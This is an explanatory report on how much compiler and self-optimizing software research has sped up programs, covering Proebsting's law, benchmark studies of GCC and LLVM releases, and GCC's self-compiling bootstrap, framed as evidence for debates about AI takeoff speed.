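# Returns to software that optimizes software: the evidence from compilers and superoptimizers

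## Compilers, speedups and what returns to self-optimization means

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. An optimizing compiler also rewrites the program to run faster without changing what it computes. Programmers have relied on optimizing compilers since the 1950s, and other tools now do related work. A superoptimizer searches possible instruction sequences for the best one, whereas a compiler applies fixed rules. An autotuner generates many versions of a piece of code, times them on the machine and keeps the fastest. A learned optimizer is a trained model that replaces the hand-designed rule for updating a neural network's weights during training.

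Each of these tools is itself a program, and people have used several of them on themselves. Compiler developers, for instance, routinely compile a compiler with itself. The gains from doing this can accumulate without compounding. They compound only if each gain makes the next one larger or easier to find. Whether that happens depends partly on what counts as an improvement, and to decide that, it helps to know what a compiler does to a program.

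### How a compiler works

The C loop below adds up the storage that `n` scanned documents need. Document `i` has `pages[i]` pages, each page is `w` by `h` pixels at one byte per pixel, and each document has a header of 4 blocks of 256 bytes.

```c
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total += pages[i] * (w * h) + 4 * 256;
```

Each trip round the loop does three multiplications and two additions.

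Most compilers handle such code in three stages, which Lattner, in *LLVM*, a chapter on the compiler toolkit he created, lays out. The front end reads the source code, checks it for errors and translates it into an intermediate representation (IR), a simple language that belongs to no particular programming language or machine. The optimizer rewrites the IR. The back end turns the result into instructions for one kind of processor. In a slightly simplified version of LLVM's IR, the body of the loop looks like this:

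```
%page  = mul i32 %w, %h
%head  = mul i32 4, 256
%count = load i32, ptr %next
%bytes = mul i32 %count, %page
%doc   = add i32 %bytes, %head
%new   = add i32 %total, %doc
```

Each line performs one operation on 32-bit integers and names the result. Because different languages and processors can share the IR, one optimizer can serve them all. Lattner points out that without a shared IR, M languages and N processors would need M × N separate compilers. A single new rewrite in the optimizer can also speed up programs in every language that uses it.

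The optimizer runs a series of passes. Each pass scans the program for one kind of pattern, checks that rewriting it is safe, and rewrites it. Constant folding, for example, replaces `4 * 256` with 1,024 during compilation, so the running program never does the multiplication. A related LLVM pass merges two successive additions of 1 into a single addition of 2.

Loop-invariant code motion deals with `w * h`. The product is the same on every trip, so the compiler moves the calculation to a point before the loop starts. After these two passes the program is equivalent to this one:

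```c
int total = 0;
int page = w * h;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total += pages[i] * page + 1024;
```

One multiplication and two additions remain per document. Vectorization then uses the processor's SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The compiled loop keeps eight running subtotals, processes eight documents per trip, and adds the subtotals together at the end. If `n` is not a multiple of eight, an ordinary loop handles the remaining documents one at a time. In *SIMD City* (2025), part of a series on compiler optimizations, the C++ developer Godbolt tried this on a loop that compares two arrays of integers. At the first setting he used, the compiler produced code that handled one integer at a time. With a higher setting and permission to use a newer processor's instructions, it produced code that handled eight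 at a time with a similar number of instructions.

One optimization pass can also create opportunities for another. Collberg (2009), in *Optimization*, lecture notes for a compiler course at the University of Arizona, works through a call to a function that raises 7 to the power 2. Inlining replaces the call with the function's body, and copy propagation fills in the known values. The loop in the function now runs exactly once, so loop unrolling replaces it with that single step, and constant folding reduces what remains to the number 49. No single pass could have produced this result. The gains compound on a very small scale, and they stop when nothing is left to compute.

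Programmers control how much of this work the compiler does by choosing an optimization level. GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, from the manual of the GNU project's compiler, covers four main ones:

- `-O0`, the default, turns most passes off, which keeps compilation cheap and the program easy to debug.
- `-O1` turns on passes that do not need a great deal of compiling time, including the one that moves repeated calculations out of loops.
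- `-O2` adds more than fifty further settings, nearly everything that does not trade a larger program for a faster one. It includes vectorization, under a cautious estimate of when vectorizing pays.
- `-O3` adds thirteen more, mostly ways of restructuring loops, and lets the compiler vectorize more freely.

Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, follows the same scheme. An old release that Lattner describes ran no optimization passes at `-O0` and 67 at `-O3`.

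### Which changes a compiler may make

All the rewrites above are meaning-preserving, which means they leave the program's outputs the same for every permitted input. For C++, cppreference's *The as-if rule* gives the fuller definition. A compiler may change a program in any way, as long as the new version's observable behavior is something the original could have done with the same input. Observable behavior is roughly what the program writes to files and shows to its user. It doesn't include running time, so the compiler is free to reduce it.

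The word "permitted" matters in that definition because the language leaves certain operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and a compiler may assume that they never happen. If a programmer checks for overflow by testing whether `n + 1` is smaller than `n`, some compilers delete the test because it is false on every permitted input.

The same rule blocks some rewrites that look harmless. Vectorizing the storage loop regroups its additions, which doesn't change the total for integers. It can change the total for floating-point numbers, the computer's version of decimals, because they are rounded after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In *When SIMD Fails* (2025), Godbolt switched a summing loop from integers to floats,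 and the compiled loop still read eight numbers per trip but added them one after another. A programmer who accepts the difference can lift the restriction with a flag. On some processors LLVM can vectorize such a sum while keeping the exact order of additions, though this is typically slower than regrouping them freely.

Correctness requirements keep compilers from reaching some of the speed a machine could deliver. Anyone who adds a new rewrite has to show that it is safe, and a faster compiler does little to shorten that work.

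### Speedup, benchmarks and Amdahl's law

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new running time, on the same machine and the same input. A program that took 10 seconds and now takes 8 has a speedup of 1.25, so it does 25% more work in the same time. It takes 20% less time to do the same work, and careless writers mix up the two percentages. Successive speedups multiply, so two speedups of 1.25 make about 1.56.

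Speedups have to be timed, because operation counts don't reliably predict them. For every eight documents, the original storage loop uses forty arithmetic operations and the final one uses three vector instructions. The final loop is unlikely to run thirteen times faster, because the processor still has to fetch the data, and Godbolt expects memory bandwidth to be the limit for loops like this.

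A benchmark is a fixed piece of work for timing computers and compilers. The standard family comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose members include hardware and software vendors, universities and researchers. In May, SPEC (2026) released the latest version, SPEC CPU 2026, which has 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in the previous version. Most derive from real applications. They include the compilers GCC and LLVM, each with more than three million lines of code, so a machine's score depends partly on how fast it runs compilers.

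For each program, the score is the time on a fixed reference machine divided by the time on the machine under test. In a worked example from SPEC, the reference machine needed 37,556 seconds for a program that plays Othello and the tested system needed about 2,956, for a score of 12.70. The overall score is the geometric mean of the program scores, the nth root of the product of n scores. The geometric mean of 4 and 1 is 2, while their ordinary mean is 2.5. With a geometric mean, the choice of reference machine doesn't affect how two systems compare.

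A SPEC score depends on the processor, the memory and the compiler together, so measuring the compiler's contribution requires holding the machine fixed and changing only the compiler or its settings. The benchmark also has to check its answers. One of SPEC's examples of a bad benchmark is a loop that runs a billion times and prints nothing, because a compiler that deletes useless work will appear to be a billion times faster than one that does not.

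Most programs spend their time in many places, and the untouched parts dilute a gain in any one of them. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the exact amount. If a part takes a fraction *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 10 of them in one function, doubling the speed of that function saves 5 seconds, for a total speedup of 100/95, or about 1.05. Doubling it again saves only 2.5 seconds, a further speedup of less than 1.03. Even if the function took no time at all, the program would still run for 90 seconds, so work on that function alone can't raise the total speedup above about 1.11.

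The same arithmetic applies to the work of improving a compiler. Suppose its developers spend 10% of their time waiting for it to compile code. If they make it run twice as fast, they get only about 5% more done, because they still think up new rewrites, prove them safe and fix bugs at the same pace as before.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"The returns" to software that optimizes software can refer to any of three numbers, and none of them can be inferred from the other two.

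The gain per year of human research is how much faster the same programs run on the same machine because people spent another year working on compilers. Proebsting's law, a half-serious rule of thumb, puts it at about 4% a year. Such gains compound, but they would do so even if every compiler researcher worked with pencil and paper, so steady exponential improvement is not by itself evidence of feedback from better compilers to further gains.

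The gain from self-application is the improvement an optimizer achieves when its developers run it on its own code or settings. How that gain compounds depends on the round gain, *k*, which is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible in the next round. If a compiler makes itself 10% faster, which makes a further 5% possible, which in turn makes 2.5% possible, then *k* is one half and the total levels off at about 21%, however many rounds follow. If *k* were 1, every round would yield another 10%, and if it were above 1, each round would yield more than the one before.

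Headroom is the gap between the code in use and the fastest code that would do the same job. The storage loop still has some after all three passes. It does one multiplication and two additions per document, but algebra turns the total into `page` times the sum of all the page counts, plus 1,024 times `n`, which needs only one addition per document. A compiler without a rule for this algebra will not find the faster version, however quickly the compiler runs.

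Comparing two good compilers can also show room for improvement. In Godbolt's *Loop-Invariant Code Motion* (2025), Clang moved a function call out of a loop, while GCC called the function twice per iteration, even though he had marked it as depending only on its inputs. A GCC maintainer suggested that the function's return type was blocking the analysis. Such comparisons give only a lower bound on the possible improvement, since both compilers may be missing something better. On the blog post that announced Regehr's *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, a reader asked how much better compilers could do with ten times as long to run and no new research. The reply was that nobody really knows. Another reader proposed comparing the running time of the optimizer's output with that of the fastest possible machine code, which would be the right measure.

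Confusing these quantities leads to bad inferences. Slow yearly progress might mean that little room for improvement remains, or that plenty remains but is hard to find. A compiler that gains a lot from compiling itself once may gain nothing from doing it again. This report therefore measures each quantity separately.

### Why AI forecasters care

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability would grow once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Arguments for a fast takeoff rest on the assumption that better AI systems find further improvements sooner. Progress then speeds up if the systems' ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them, and dies away if it grows more slowly. Forecasters summarize this balance in one number, the returns to research effort.

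Compilers and related tools are relevant because they are software that improves software, their effects have been measured for decades, and several have already been used to improve themselves. The analogy to AI research is imperfect. A conventional compiler applies only the rewrites that people have written into it, and its output can never be faster than the fastest program with the same meaning. An AI system doing research can propose a different method altogether, and its successor doesn't have to give identical outputs. Those who doubt a fast takeoff can point out that compilers have compiled themselves for decades without runaway improvement, while those who expect one can reply that this loop always left out the most important step, coming up with the next rewrite.

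## Proebsting's law: how much compiler research has sped up programs

In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, proposed that compiler advances double computing power every 18 years. He was joking at his own field's expense, since the popular version of Moore's law has hardware doubling in speed every 18 months.

Proebsting's law began as a guess, and he also suggested a way to test it. The test is to compile some benchmark programs with the same compiler, once with optimization on and once with it off, and treat the ratio of the running times as the total speedup from optimization research. He supposed a ratio of about 4 and about 36 years of research. That is two doublings in 36 years, or one every 18 years, which works out to about 3.9% a year (2^(1/18) ≈ 1.039). Scott (2001) notes in *On Proebsting's Law* that the 4 and the 36 were chosen to give 18 years.

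In *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?* (2021), Henning, a performance engineer at Oracle, got SPEC's original 1989 benchmarks to run on a 2021 server processor. One core, running code from GCC 10.2, scored about 17,800 times the VAX 11/780, the 1978 minicomputer that served as SPEC's reference machine. Compiler work at Proebsting's rate would account for a factor of about 5 over those 43 years, leaving a factor of more than 3,000 for hardware. The total is somewhat inflated because several of the old benchmarks read no input, so a modern compiler can compute part of their answer before the program runs.

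### Optimized against unoptimized code

Scott ran Proebsting's experiment on a workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor, using the SPEC95 benchmarks. He took the optimized scores from the manufacturer's best published results on a nearly identical machine, reasoning that a vendor would choose its compiler settings carefully. He compiled the programs himself at `-O0` to get the unoptimized scores.

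With optimization, the eight integer programs, which include a compiler and a Lisp interpreter, ran 3.3 times as fast on average (range 2.4 to 5.0). The nine floating-point programs, mostly scientific simulations, ran 8.1 times as fast on average. Scott dated compiler research from 1955 and calculated a speedup of 2.8% a year for the integer programs and 4.9% for the floating-point programs. (Exact compounding over 45 years gives 2.7% and 4.8%.) He concluded that the law was probably true, and that integer programs had sped up a little more slowly than it states.

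Scott acknowledged a bias that makes his measured ratio too small. Even at `-O0`, the Alpha's C compiler replaced wasteful short runs of instructions and chose instructions by estimated cost, so his unoptimized code was better than anything a 1950s compiler would have produced. But he noted that both techniques were known by the mid-1960s, and that if research is dated from then, the integer programs still gained only 3.6% a year.

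Scott's floating-point figure of 8.1 mixes the effect of optimization with the difference between two compilers, because the unoptimized version came from the GNU Fortran compiler and the optimized scores came from the manufacturer. It is also an arithmetic mean, raised by two programs with ratios near 17. The geometric mean of the same nine ratios is 6.9, or about 4.4% a year.

A deeper problem with both figures is that a ratio measured in 2001 gives the total gain but not its timing. A factor of 3.3 after 45 years could come from steady gains of 2.7% a year, or from compilers that reached a factor of 3 by 1970 and barely improved afterward.

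A recent repeat of the experiment suggests that the ratio is a poor measure of accumulated research. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025), a paper about generating test programs automatically, reports that 28 SPEC CPU 2017 programs compiled with Clang 20 took 2.44 times as many processor cycles at `-O0` as at `-O3`. If research simply added to the ratio, it should have grown since Scott's experiment, but it is smaller. Compilers have not got worse, but the processor, the programs and the `-O0` baseline are all different, and these differences evidently affect the ratio more than a quarter of a century of compiler work.

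In the same data, most of the speedup came from the basic optimizations in `-O1`, which made programs 2.32 times as fast as the unoptimized versions. `-O2` and `-O3` together removed only about another 5% of the cycles.

### New releases against old ones

A better test keeps the machine and the programs fixed and changes only the age of the compiler.

Vladimir Makarov, a GCC developer, timed nine releases of GCC from 2003 to 2010 on one computer, using programs from SPEC's 2000 suite. Derek Jones analyzed the results in *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time*, using a regression that gives each program its own starting level so that differences between programs don't hide the trend. The 12 integer programs ran about 0.6% faster with each release when compiled as 32-bit code and 1.4% faster as 64-bit code. Releases came roughly once a year, so these programs would take between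 50 and 115 years to double in speed. Floating-point programs written in C gained 12% per release as 32-bit code, but that estimate rests on very few programs and has a wide margin of error. The gain was only 1.4% per release for 64-bit code.

Jones concluded that either seven years of new optimizations had made no real difference, or SPEC programs compiled at standard settings had stopped being a useful way to measure GCC. A reader, Magnus, objected that the tests had GCC compile for the Pentium 4, an old processor, so later releases could not use newer instructions. Makarov also ran each program only once, although SPEC's rules call for three runs.

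Kapoulkine (2022), in a blog post also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, ran a similar test on his own library for processing 3D meshes. He compiled it with LLVM 2.7, from 2010, and LLVM 11, from 2020. Proebsting's law implies a speedup of about 1.5 over that span. Across the library's 12 main algorithms at `-O2`, the geometric mean of the speedups was 1.13, or 1.2% a year. Two of the algorithms ran about 5% slower with the newer compiler. LLVM 11 also took 2.2 times as long as LLVM 2.7 to compile the library. Kapoulkine jokingly revised the law to say that compilers double computing power every 50 years, and that the interval is still growing.

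He warns against reading too much into an evening's experiment. He had already profiled and tuned these algorithms by hand, which lowered the result because he had probably made some of the compiler's optimizations himself. The four simplest routines that he had written directly in vector instructions gained only 2% to 8%.

A larger test comes from a group of academic researchers who posted *Performance Regression in LLVM* on the LLVM project's forum. They compiled eight SPEC CPU 2017 programs with seven versions of Clang, from 8 to 20, and ran each five times on the same Intel server. These are the speedups of Clang 20 over Clang 8 at `-O2`:

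| Program | What it does | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| perlbench | runs Perl scripts | 1.02 |
| gcc | compiles C | 1.16 |
| mcf | schedules vehicles | 1.03 |
| xalancbmk | transforms XML | 1.03 |
| x264 | encodes video | 1.47 |
| deepsjeng | plays chess | 1.00 |
| leela | plays Go | 1.07 |
| xz | compresses data | 1.18 |

The geometric mean speedup from Clang 8 to Clang 20 is 1.11. The two releases are about six years apart, so that is 1.8% a year. Proebsting's law predicts a speedup of 1.26 over the same period. Much of the gain comes from the video encoder, without which the mean is 1.07, or 1.1% a year. The means at `-O3` are nearly the same, about 1.11 with the encoder and 1.06 without it.

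The title of the post refers to something else the group noticed. Progress was not steady, and newer versions often lost ground. At `-O3`, the Perl program ran fastest when compiled with Clang 8, the oldest version in the test. The group had at first stopped at Clang 18 and found that it gave the best `-O3` result on none of the eight programs. (They later timed the compilers on Clang's own source code, which the next section takes up.)

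In the tables, the XML and Go programs compiled at `-O1` became more than twice as fast between Clang 12 and Clang 14. At `-O2`, the same two programs gained only 3% and 7% over the whole six years, and Clang 20's `-O1` code for them is still slightly slower than its `-O2` code. The `-O1` speedup therefore probably came from running passes that `-O2` already had, rather than from new optimizations.

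GCC 15, released in 2025, provides a clearer case. Intel (2025) reported that it produced code 11.34% faster than GCC 14's on the floating-point programs of SPEC CPU 2017 at `-O2`. Most of that gain came from vectorization. Since GCC 12, `-O2` had vectorized a loop only if the compiler knew the number of iterations in advance and that number was a multiple of the vector size. GCC 15 dropped that restriction. At `-Ofast`, a more aggressive setting, the gain on the suite was 1.1%. People whose build scripts used the default setting therefore benefited most, while those already compiling for maximum speed saw an ordinary year's progress.

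Other changes in GCC 15 did add new abilities, and one of them shows what a year of compiler work tends to involve. It applies to loops that stop early, such as one that scans a list for the first positive number. A vectorized version reads several elements at once, so it may read past the point where the original would have stopped, and the program crashes if it isn't allowed to access that memory. GCC 14 vectorized such loops only when it could rule this out in advance. Christina (2025) explains in *GCC 15* that the new release handles the first few elements one at a time until the address is a multiple of the vector size. After that, each vector read stays inside one page of memory, and since the original loop would have touched that page too, the read is safe. Christina, who works on GCC at Arm, estimated the overall gain on integer programs at 3% to 5% on Arm's server processors. The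 same post lists dozens of changes of this kind and some gaps left for GCC 16, including early-exit loops on processors whose vector length isn't known at compile time.

### What happened when the benchmarks changed

SPEC's new suite made it possible to tell whether small gains mean that compilers have stopped improving or that the benchmarks have gone stale. Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026*, ran GCC 13, 14 and 15 on both the 2017 and the 2026 programs, across nine processors from four manufacturers. From GCC 13 to GCC 15, integer programs sped up by 4% in the old suite and 8% in the new one. Floating-point programs slowed by 1% in the old suite and sped up by 5% in the new one. The two releases are two years apart, so the 8% gain works out to 3.9% a year, the rate Proebsting guessed.

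The paper suggests that compiler developers had used up the easy improvements on the 2017 programs after nearly a decade of testing against them, and that the new programs offered new ones. That is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because some companies that contribute to GCC are also SPEC members, so a few compiler developers may have known which programs were coming.

A single program accounts for part of the difference. Stockfish, a chess engine that scores positions with a small neural network, needed as few as a third as many instructions when compiled with GCC 15 instead of GCC 13. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)*, a programmer traced the cause on a desktop Intel processor. The network multiplies signed 8-bit weights by unsigned 8-bit inputs and adds up the products, but the processor's basic vector instructions multiply only 16-bit numbers, so the compiler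 has to widen both first. To do this, GCC 14 subtracted 128 from every input to make it signed, then added a correction to every result. GCC 15 widens the inputs directly. The time for one of the Stockfish tests fell from 77 seconds to 49.

Setting a flag that lets the compiler use all of the processor's instructions saved more time than a year of compiler development did. With the flag, the older GCC 14 finished the same test in 32 seconds, because newer chips have one instruction that does the whole multiply-and-add on 8-bit numbers.

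The next table lists the comparisons between compiler releases, including two not discussed above. *Collective Mind, Part II* (2015) found that code for a neural network ran only 4% faster with GCC 4.9, from 2014, than with GCC 4.1, from 2006. The paper on generating test programs compared GCC 5 with GCC 14, released nine years later, on one generated program. Running time at `-O3` fell 27%, a speedup of 1.37, and compiling took 42% longer.

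| Compilers | Test programs | Span | Gain per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.2 to 4.5 | 12 integer, SPEC 2000 | 7 years | 0.6% to 1.4% | Jones |
| GCC 4.1 to 4.9 | 1 neural network | 8 years | 0.5% | *Collective Mind, Part II* |
| LLVM 2.7 to 11 | 12 mesh algorithms | 10 years | 1.2% | Kapoulkine |
| GCC 5 to 14 | 1 generated program | 9 years | 3.6% | *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation* |
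| Clang 8 to 20 | 8 from SPEC 2017 | 6 years | 1.8% (1.1% without x264) | *Performance Regression in LLVM* |
| GCC 13 to 15 | SPEC 2017, integer | 2 years | 2.0% | Li and colleagues |
| GCC 13 to 15 | SPEC 2017, floating-point | 2 years | −0.5% | Li and colleagues |
| GCC 13 to 15 | SPEC 2026, integer | 2 years | 3.9% | Li and colleagues |
| GCC 13 to 15 | SPEC 2026, floating-point | 2 years | 2.5% | Li and colleagues |

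Comparisons that cover many real programs over a long span mostly find speedups of 1% to 2% a year. At 1% a year speed doubles in 70 years, and at 2% in 35. Proebsting's doubling time of 18 years looks like the optimistic end of the range, reached on programs the compiler's developers had not yet tuned it for. The returns to research also depend on how much research produced these speedups, which this report calculates later.

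### Programs that gained far more

Some gains were much larger than the average of 1% or 2%, nearly all of them in numerical code. The classic case is matrix300, a program in the 1989 SPEC suite that multiplies large matrices. Compiler writers found they could apply a technique called blocking, which reorders the work so that the program finishes with one small tile of the matrix before moving to the next. The numbers it needs then stay in the processor's fast cache memory instead of being fetched repeatedly from main memory. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a set of textbook exercises, notes that the speedup grows with the size of the matrix, so a tester can make it look bigger by choosing a larger matrix. SPEC left the program out of its next suite.

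The gap between compilers of the same age can also be large. *A64FX* (2021) reports tests on a Fujitsu processor built for scientific computing. On a set of small stand-ins for American supercomputing applications, switching from Fujitsu's own compiler to LLVM or GCC gave an average speedup of 1.65, but a median of only 1.09. One program, XSBench, ran 6.7 times as fast because of an LLVM extension that restructures nested loops.

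That gap between mean and median is typical. In numerical code, a compiler improvement often does nothing for most programs but greatly speeds up the few that contain the right kind of loop. Proebsting's law is therefore far too pessimistic for someone who runs one of those few programs and, if anything, too optimistic for someone who runs a hundred assorted ones.

### How much of this is noise

When the yearly gain is 1% or 2%, small measurement errors matter a great deal, and repeating the test doesn't remove all of them. A program's speed depends partly on where its code and data sit in memory, since that affects how well they fit the cache. Any change to the compiler alters this layout, which may make the program faster or slower for reasons unrelated to the optimization. Running the same compiled file five times gives similar timings because the layout is much the same each time.

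Mytkowicz and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, showed that details few experimenters would think to report could decide whether `-O3` looked faster or slower than `-O2`. Examples include the order in which the build tool joined the compiled files and the total length of the user's environment variables.

Curtsinger and Berger (2013) built a tool called Stabilizer to deal with the problem. It repeatedly moves a program's code, stack and heap data to new random positions while the program runs, so that lucky and unlucky layouts average out and ordinary statistical tests apply. Using it on SPEC programs compiled with LLVM, they found that `-O2` was a real improvement over `-O1`, but they could not distinguish the effect of `-O3` over `-O2` from random noise. Jones had reached a similar view of GCC because the differences between `-O2` and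 `-O3` in Makarov's data were too small and erratic for him to fit a reliable model.

An LLVM developer raised the same worry about the forum study, noting that many of the results lie within 0.5% of each other, a difference that layout alone could explain. That casts doubt on some of the study's regressions, such as a 0.2% loss on the Go program. It matters much less for the six-year totals, because gains of 16% on one program and 47% on another are far larger than layout could produce. Comparisons across many releases are therefore fairly trustworthy, but claims about a single release's gain of 1% or so, or about `-O3` against `-O2`, deserve little weight.

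### Why the gains are small

Compiler writers may have found the big improvements early. The strength of `-O1` fits this, as does the contrast between SPEC's old and new suites. Jones lists it as a possible reason for his flat results, since GCC was over 20 years old by then and may already have had every worthwhile optimization.

Other evidence shows that programs could have run much faster than compilers were making them run. *Collective Mind* reports that trying at least 100 combinations of settings on the 2006 version of GCC made the neural-network code 27% faster, nearly seven times the gain from eight years of new releases at the default setting. An eight-year-old version of another compiler, PathScale, also beat the then-current GCC and LLVM on that code. So where gains have run out, the limit seems to be on what a fixed set of general rules can do for the programs compiler developers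 already watch, and we can infer little from it about how fast the programs could run.

Robison (2001) argues in *Impact of Economics on Compiler Optimization* that most published optimizations never reach commercial compilers because they help too few customers to repay the cost of building and maintaining them. A compiler written for one group of users could include the optimizations that group needs, but it would cost too much to write. He proposes letting programmers define optimizations for their own code.

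The forum discussion supports part of this. An LLVM developer explained that any testing beyond the basic correctness checks depends on volunteers, and that a slowdown on SPEC won't necessarily be fixed, especially if the fix would hurt other programs. Sony and the software consultancy Igalia have since set up regular SPEC runs for their own purposes. A new pass also adds compile time to every user's builds, whether or not it finds anything to improve. Regehr takes a more favorable view of the economics in *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, noting that hand-optimized code costs more to maintain than portable source code.

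The argument about AI depends on which explanation is right. Cheap, tireless AI researchers will find little if the good rewrites have run out, but they could do a great deal if good rewrites exist and are too expensive to build for a narrow audience, at least until that backlog is gone. The 27% from tuning alone somewhat supports the second explanation, although choosing among existing settings is much easier than inventing and proving new rewrites.

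Some of the speedup credited to hardware may also come from compilers. *moores law of code optimization* (2015), a post on a computer science blog, mentions the objection that some compiler optimizations eventually move into the processor, after which nobody credits the compiler for them. Tests on older machines also miss the work of supporting new processors. Much of Intel's effort on GCC 15, for example, went into instructions for a server chip that had not yet come out. The Stockfish flag shows how much such work can speed up a program. The processor designers supplied the fast multiply-and-add instruction, but the program benefits only because someone programmed the compiler to use it where appropriate.

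Proebsting thought compiler researchers should work on something else, and wrote that "perhaps programmer productivity is a more fruitful arena." In a later talk, quoted in a blog post by jjwiseman (2005), *The Least Important Open Problem in Programming Languages*, he used that phrase to describe speeding up programs through compiler optimization. He said Moore's law was enough and challenged his audience to name one significant product that had needed an optimizing compiler to be viable. The first commenter on the blog post named the *Doom* series of video games.

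Bill Pugh, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland whom Scott cites, answered that nobody will turn down a free 3.3-fold speedup. He also argued that optimization can itself raise productivity, because it lets programmers use convenient high-level features without slowing their programs. Regehr similarly expects programmers to write most future software in languages that depend on the optimizer to remove layers of abstraction.

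One example from the tests of generated programs is V, a young programming language with two compilers. One produces machine code directly with almost no optimization, and the other translates V into C, which a C compiler then optimizes and compiles. A large program took about 3,200 seconds to run when built with the first compiler and about 270 when built with the second, a factor of 12, compared with 2.4 for SPEC's programs. Some of the difference must come from the immaturity of V's own code generator, but the optimizer clearly speeds up V programs more than C programs.

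SPEC's suites consist of C, C++ and Fortran programs, so they can't show where people used better optimization to make programming easier instead of making programs faster. Compiler developers have done this too. LLVM is written in C++ and relies on an optimizer to reduce the overhead of its abstractions. If that lets its developers write new passes sooner, better compilers do speed up compiler research, in a way that none of these timings would detect.

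## What happens when a compiler compiles itself

Many compilers are self-hosting, meaning they are written in the language they compile. GCC and Clang, for instance, are C++ programs that compile C++. Mössenböck points out in *Compiler Construction*, an essay on the methods of the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth, that any improvement to the code such a compiler generates also makes the compiler itself faster.

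In principle, a better compiler could compile its own source code to produce a faster compiler, which could compile the source again, and so on. GCC's developers run this loop whenever they build the compiler, and it stops after one turn.

### GCC's three-stage bootstrap

To build a new version of GCC, you need a working compiler, usually an older one on the same machine. By default, the build then compiles the new source three times. GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes this procedure, which is called bootstrapping.

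| Result | Which compiler built it | Whose optimizations its code contains |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | the old compiler | the old compiler's |
| Stage 2 | stage 1 | the new compiler's |
| Stage 3 | stage 2 | the new compiler's |

At the end, the build compares the machine code of stages 2 and 3, which should be the same.

Stages 2 and 3 should match because compilers preserve meaning. Different compilers translate stages 1 and 2, but from the same source, so both follow the same logic and produce the same output from the same input, though one takes longer. Here both compile GCC's source, with stage 1 producing stage 2 and stage 2 producing stage 3, so stages 2 and 3 are identical. Further rounds would produce the same program again, which makes it a fixed point of the process.

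Suppose stage 1 takes 100 minutes to compile the source, and the new version generates code that runs 1.1 times as fast as the old compiler's. Stage 2 then compiles the source in about 91 minutes, as do stage 3 and every later stage.

The speed of a compiler has no effect on the speed of the code it produces. If stage 1 ran a thousand times faster, stage 2 would be identical. The round gain *k* is therefore zero.

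GCC's developers use the fixed point as a test. If stages 2 and 3 differ, according to GCC's installation guide, stage 2 has normally compiled GCC incorrectly, and the person building it should report a potentially serious bug. To check that asking for debugging information doesn't change the code, the default build leaves this information out of stage 2, includes it in stage 3, and strips it before comparing them. An optional fourth stage exists to work around an old compiler that makes mistakes.

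Each new release can produce the one-time gain again, because people have added new optimizations to the source since the previous release. The writer Ted Chiang has used this pattern to argue against runaway self-improvement in AI, an argument that a later section examines.

### A compiler that runs out of time

The fixed point depends on the compiler finishing its work. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of self-improving AI, described an exception, a compiler with so many possible optimizations to try that it stops at a time limit and keeps whatever it has found. A faster copy would try more of them before the limit, so its output could be better than its predecessor's.

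He worked out a case in which the first round makes the compiler 20% faster. Let *s*(*n*) be the speed of the compiler after *n* rounds, with the unoptimized compiler at *s*(0) = 1. Assume that the speedup it finds is proportional to the amount of searching it does, which is proportional to its speed. Then

*s*(*n*+1) = 1 + 0.2 *s*(*n*).

The first round gives a speed of 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. The 1.2-speed compiler searches 1.2 times as much and finds a gain of 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, so the second round gives 1.24, and the third gives 1.248. The speed approaches a limit *s* that satisfies *s* = 1 + 0.2*s*, so *s* = 1/0.8 = 1.25.

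The successive gains are 20, 4 and 0.8 percentage points, and each is a fifth of the one before. That ratio is *k*:

*k* = (*s*(*n*+2) − *s*(*n*+1)) / (*s*(*n*+1) − *s*(*n*)) = 0.2.

With a first gain of *g* and a constant *k* below 1, the total gain is *g*/(1 − *k*), here 0.2/0.8 = 25%.

Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional returns unrealistic, and it is generous, because searches usually find the easy improvements first. If the first round still finds 20% but each doubling of search time adds only 5 percentage points, the rounds give 20%, 21.3% and 21.4%, and *k* is about 0.06. Even with proportional returns, *k* would reach 1 only if the compiler doubled its own speed in the first round. Growth would still end when the headroom ran out.

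Ordinary compilers mostly limit their effort by counting steps or measuring code size, so the same source produces the same output on a fast or a slow machine. If GCC stopped its searches after a set time, stages 2 and 3 could differ without any bug, and the test that compares them would be useless.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compares a self-optimizing compiler, which speeds itself up once and then makes no further improvements, to a single bond. In his example, a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. His total earnings after *t* years rise from 100,000*t* to 100,500*t*, which is still a straight line. If he held $100,000 of bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow by 4% every year, and the growth would compound.

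He also gives a test, which is to hand someone extra money and see whether their later income rises. An extra $10,000 won't raise the later income of someone who buys a $100 bond every year regardless, but it will for someone who invests half of any money he finds. GCC fails the test because extra speed in stage 1 has disappeared by stage 2.

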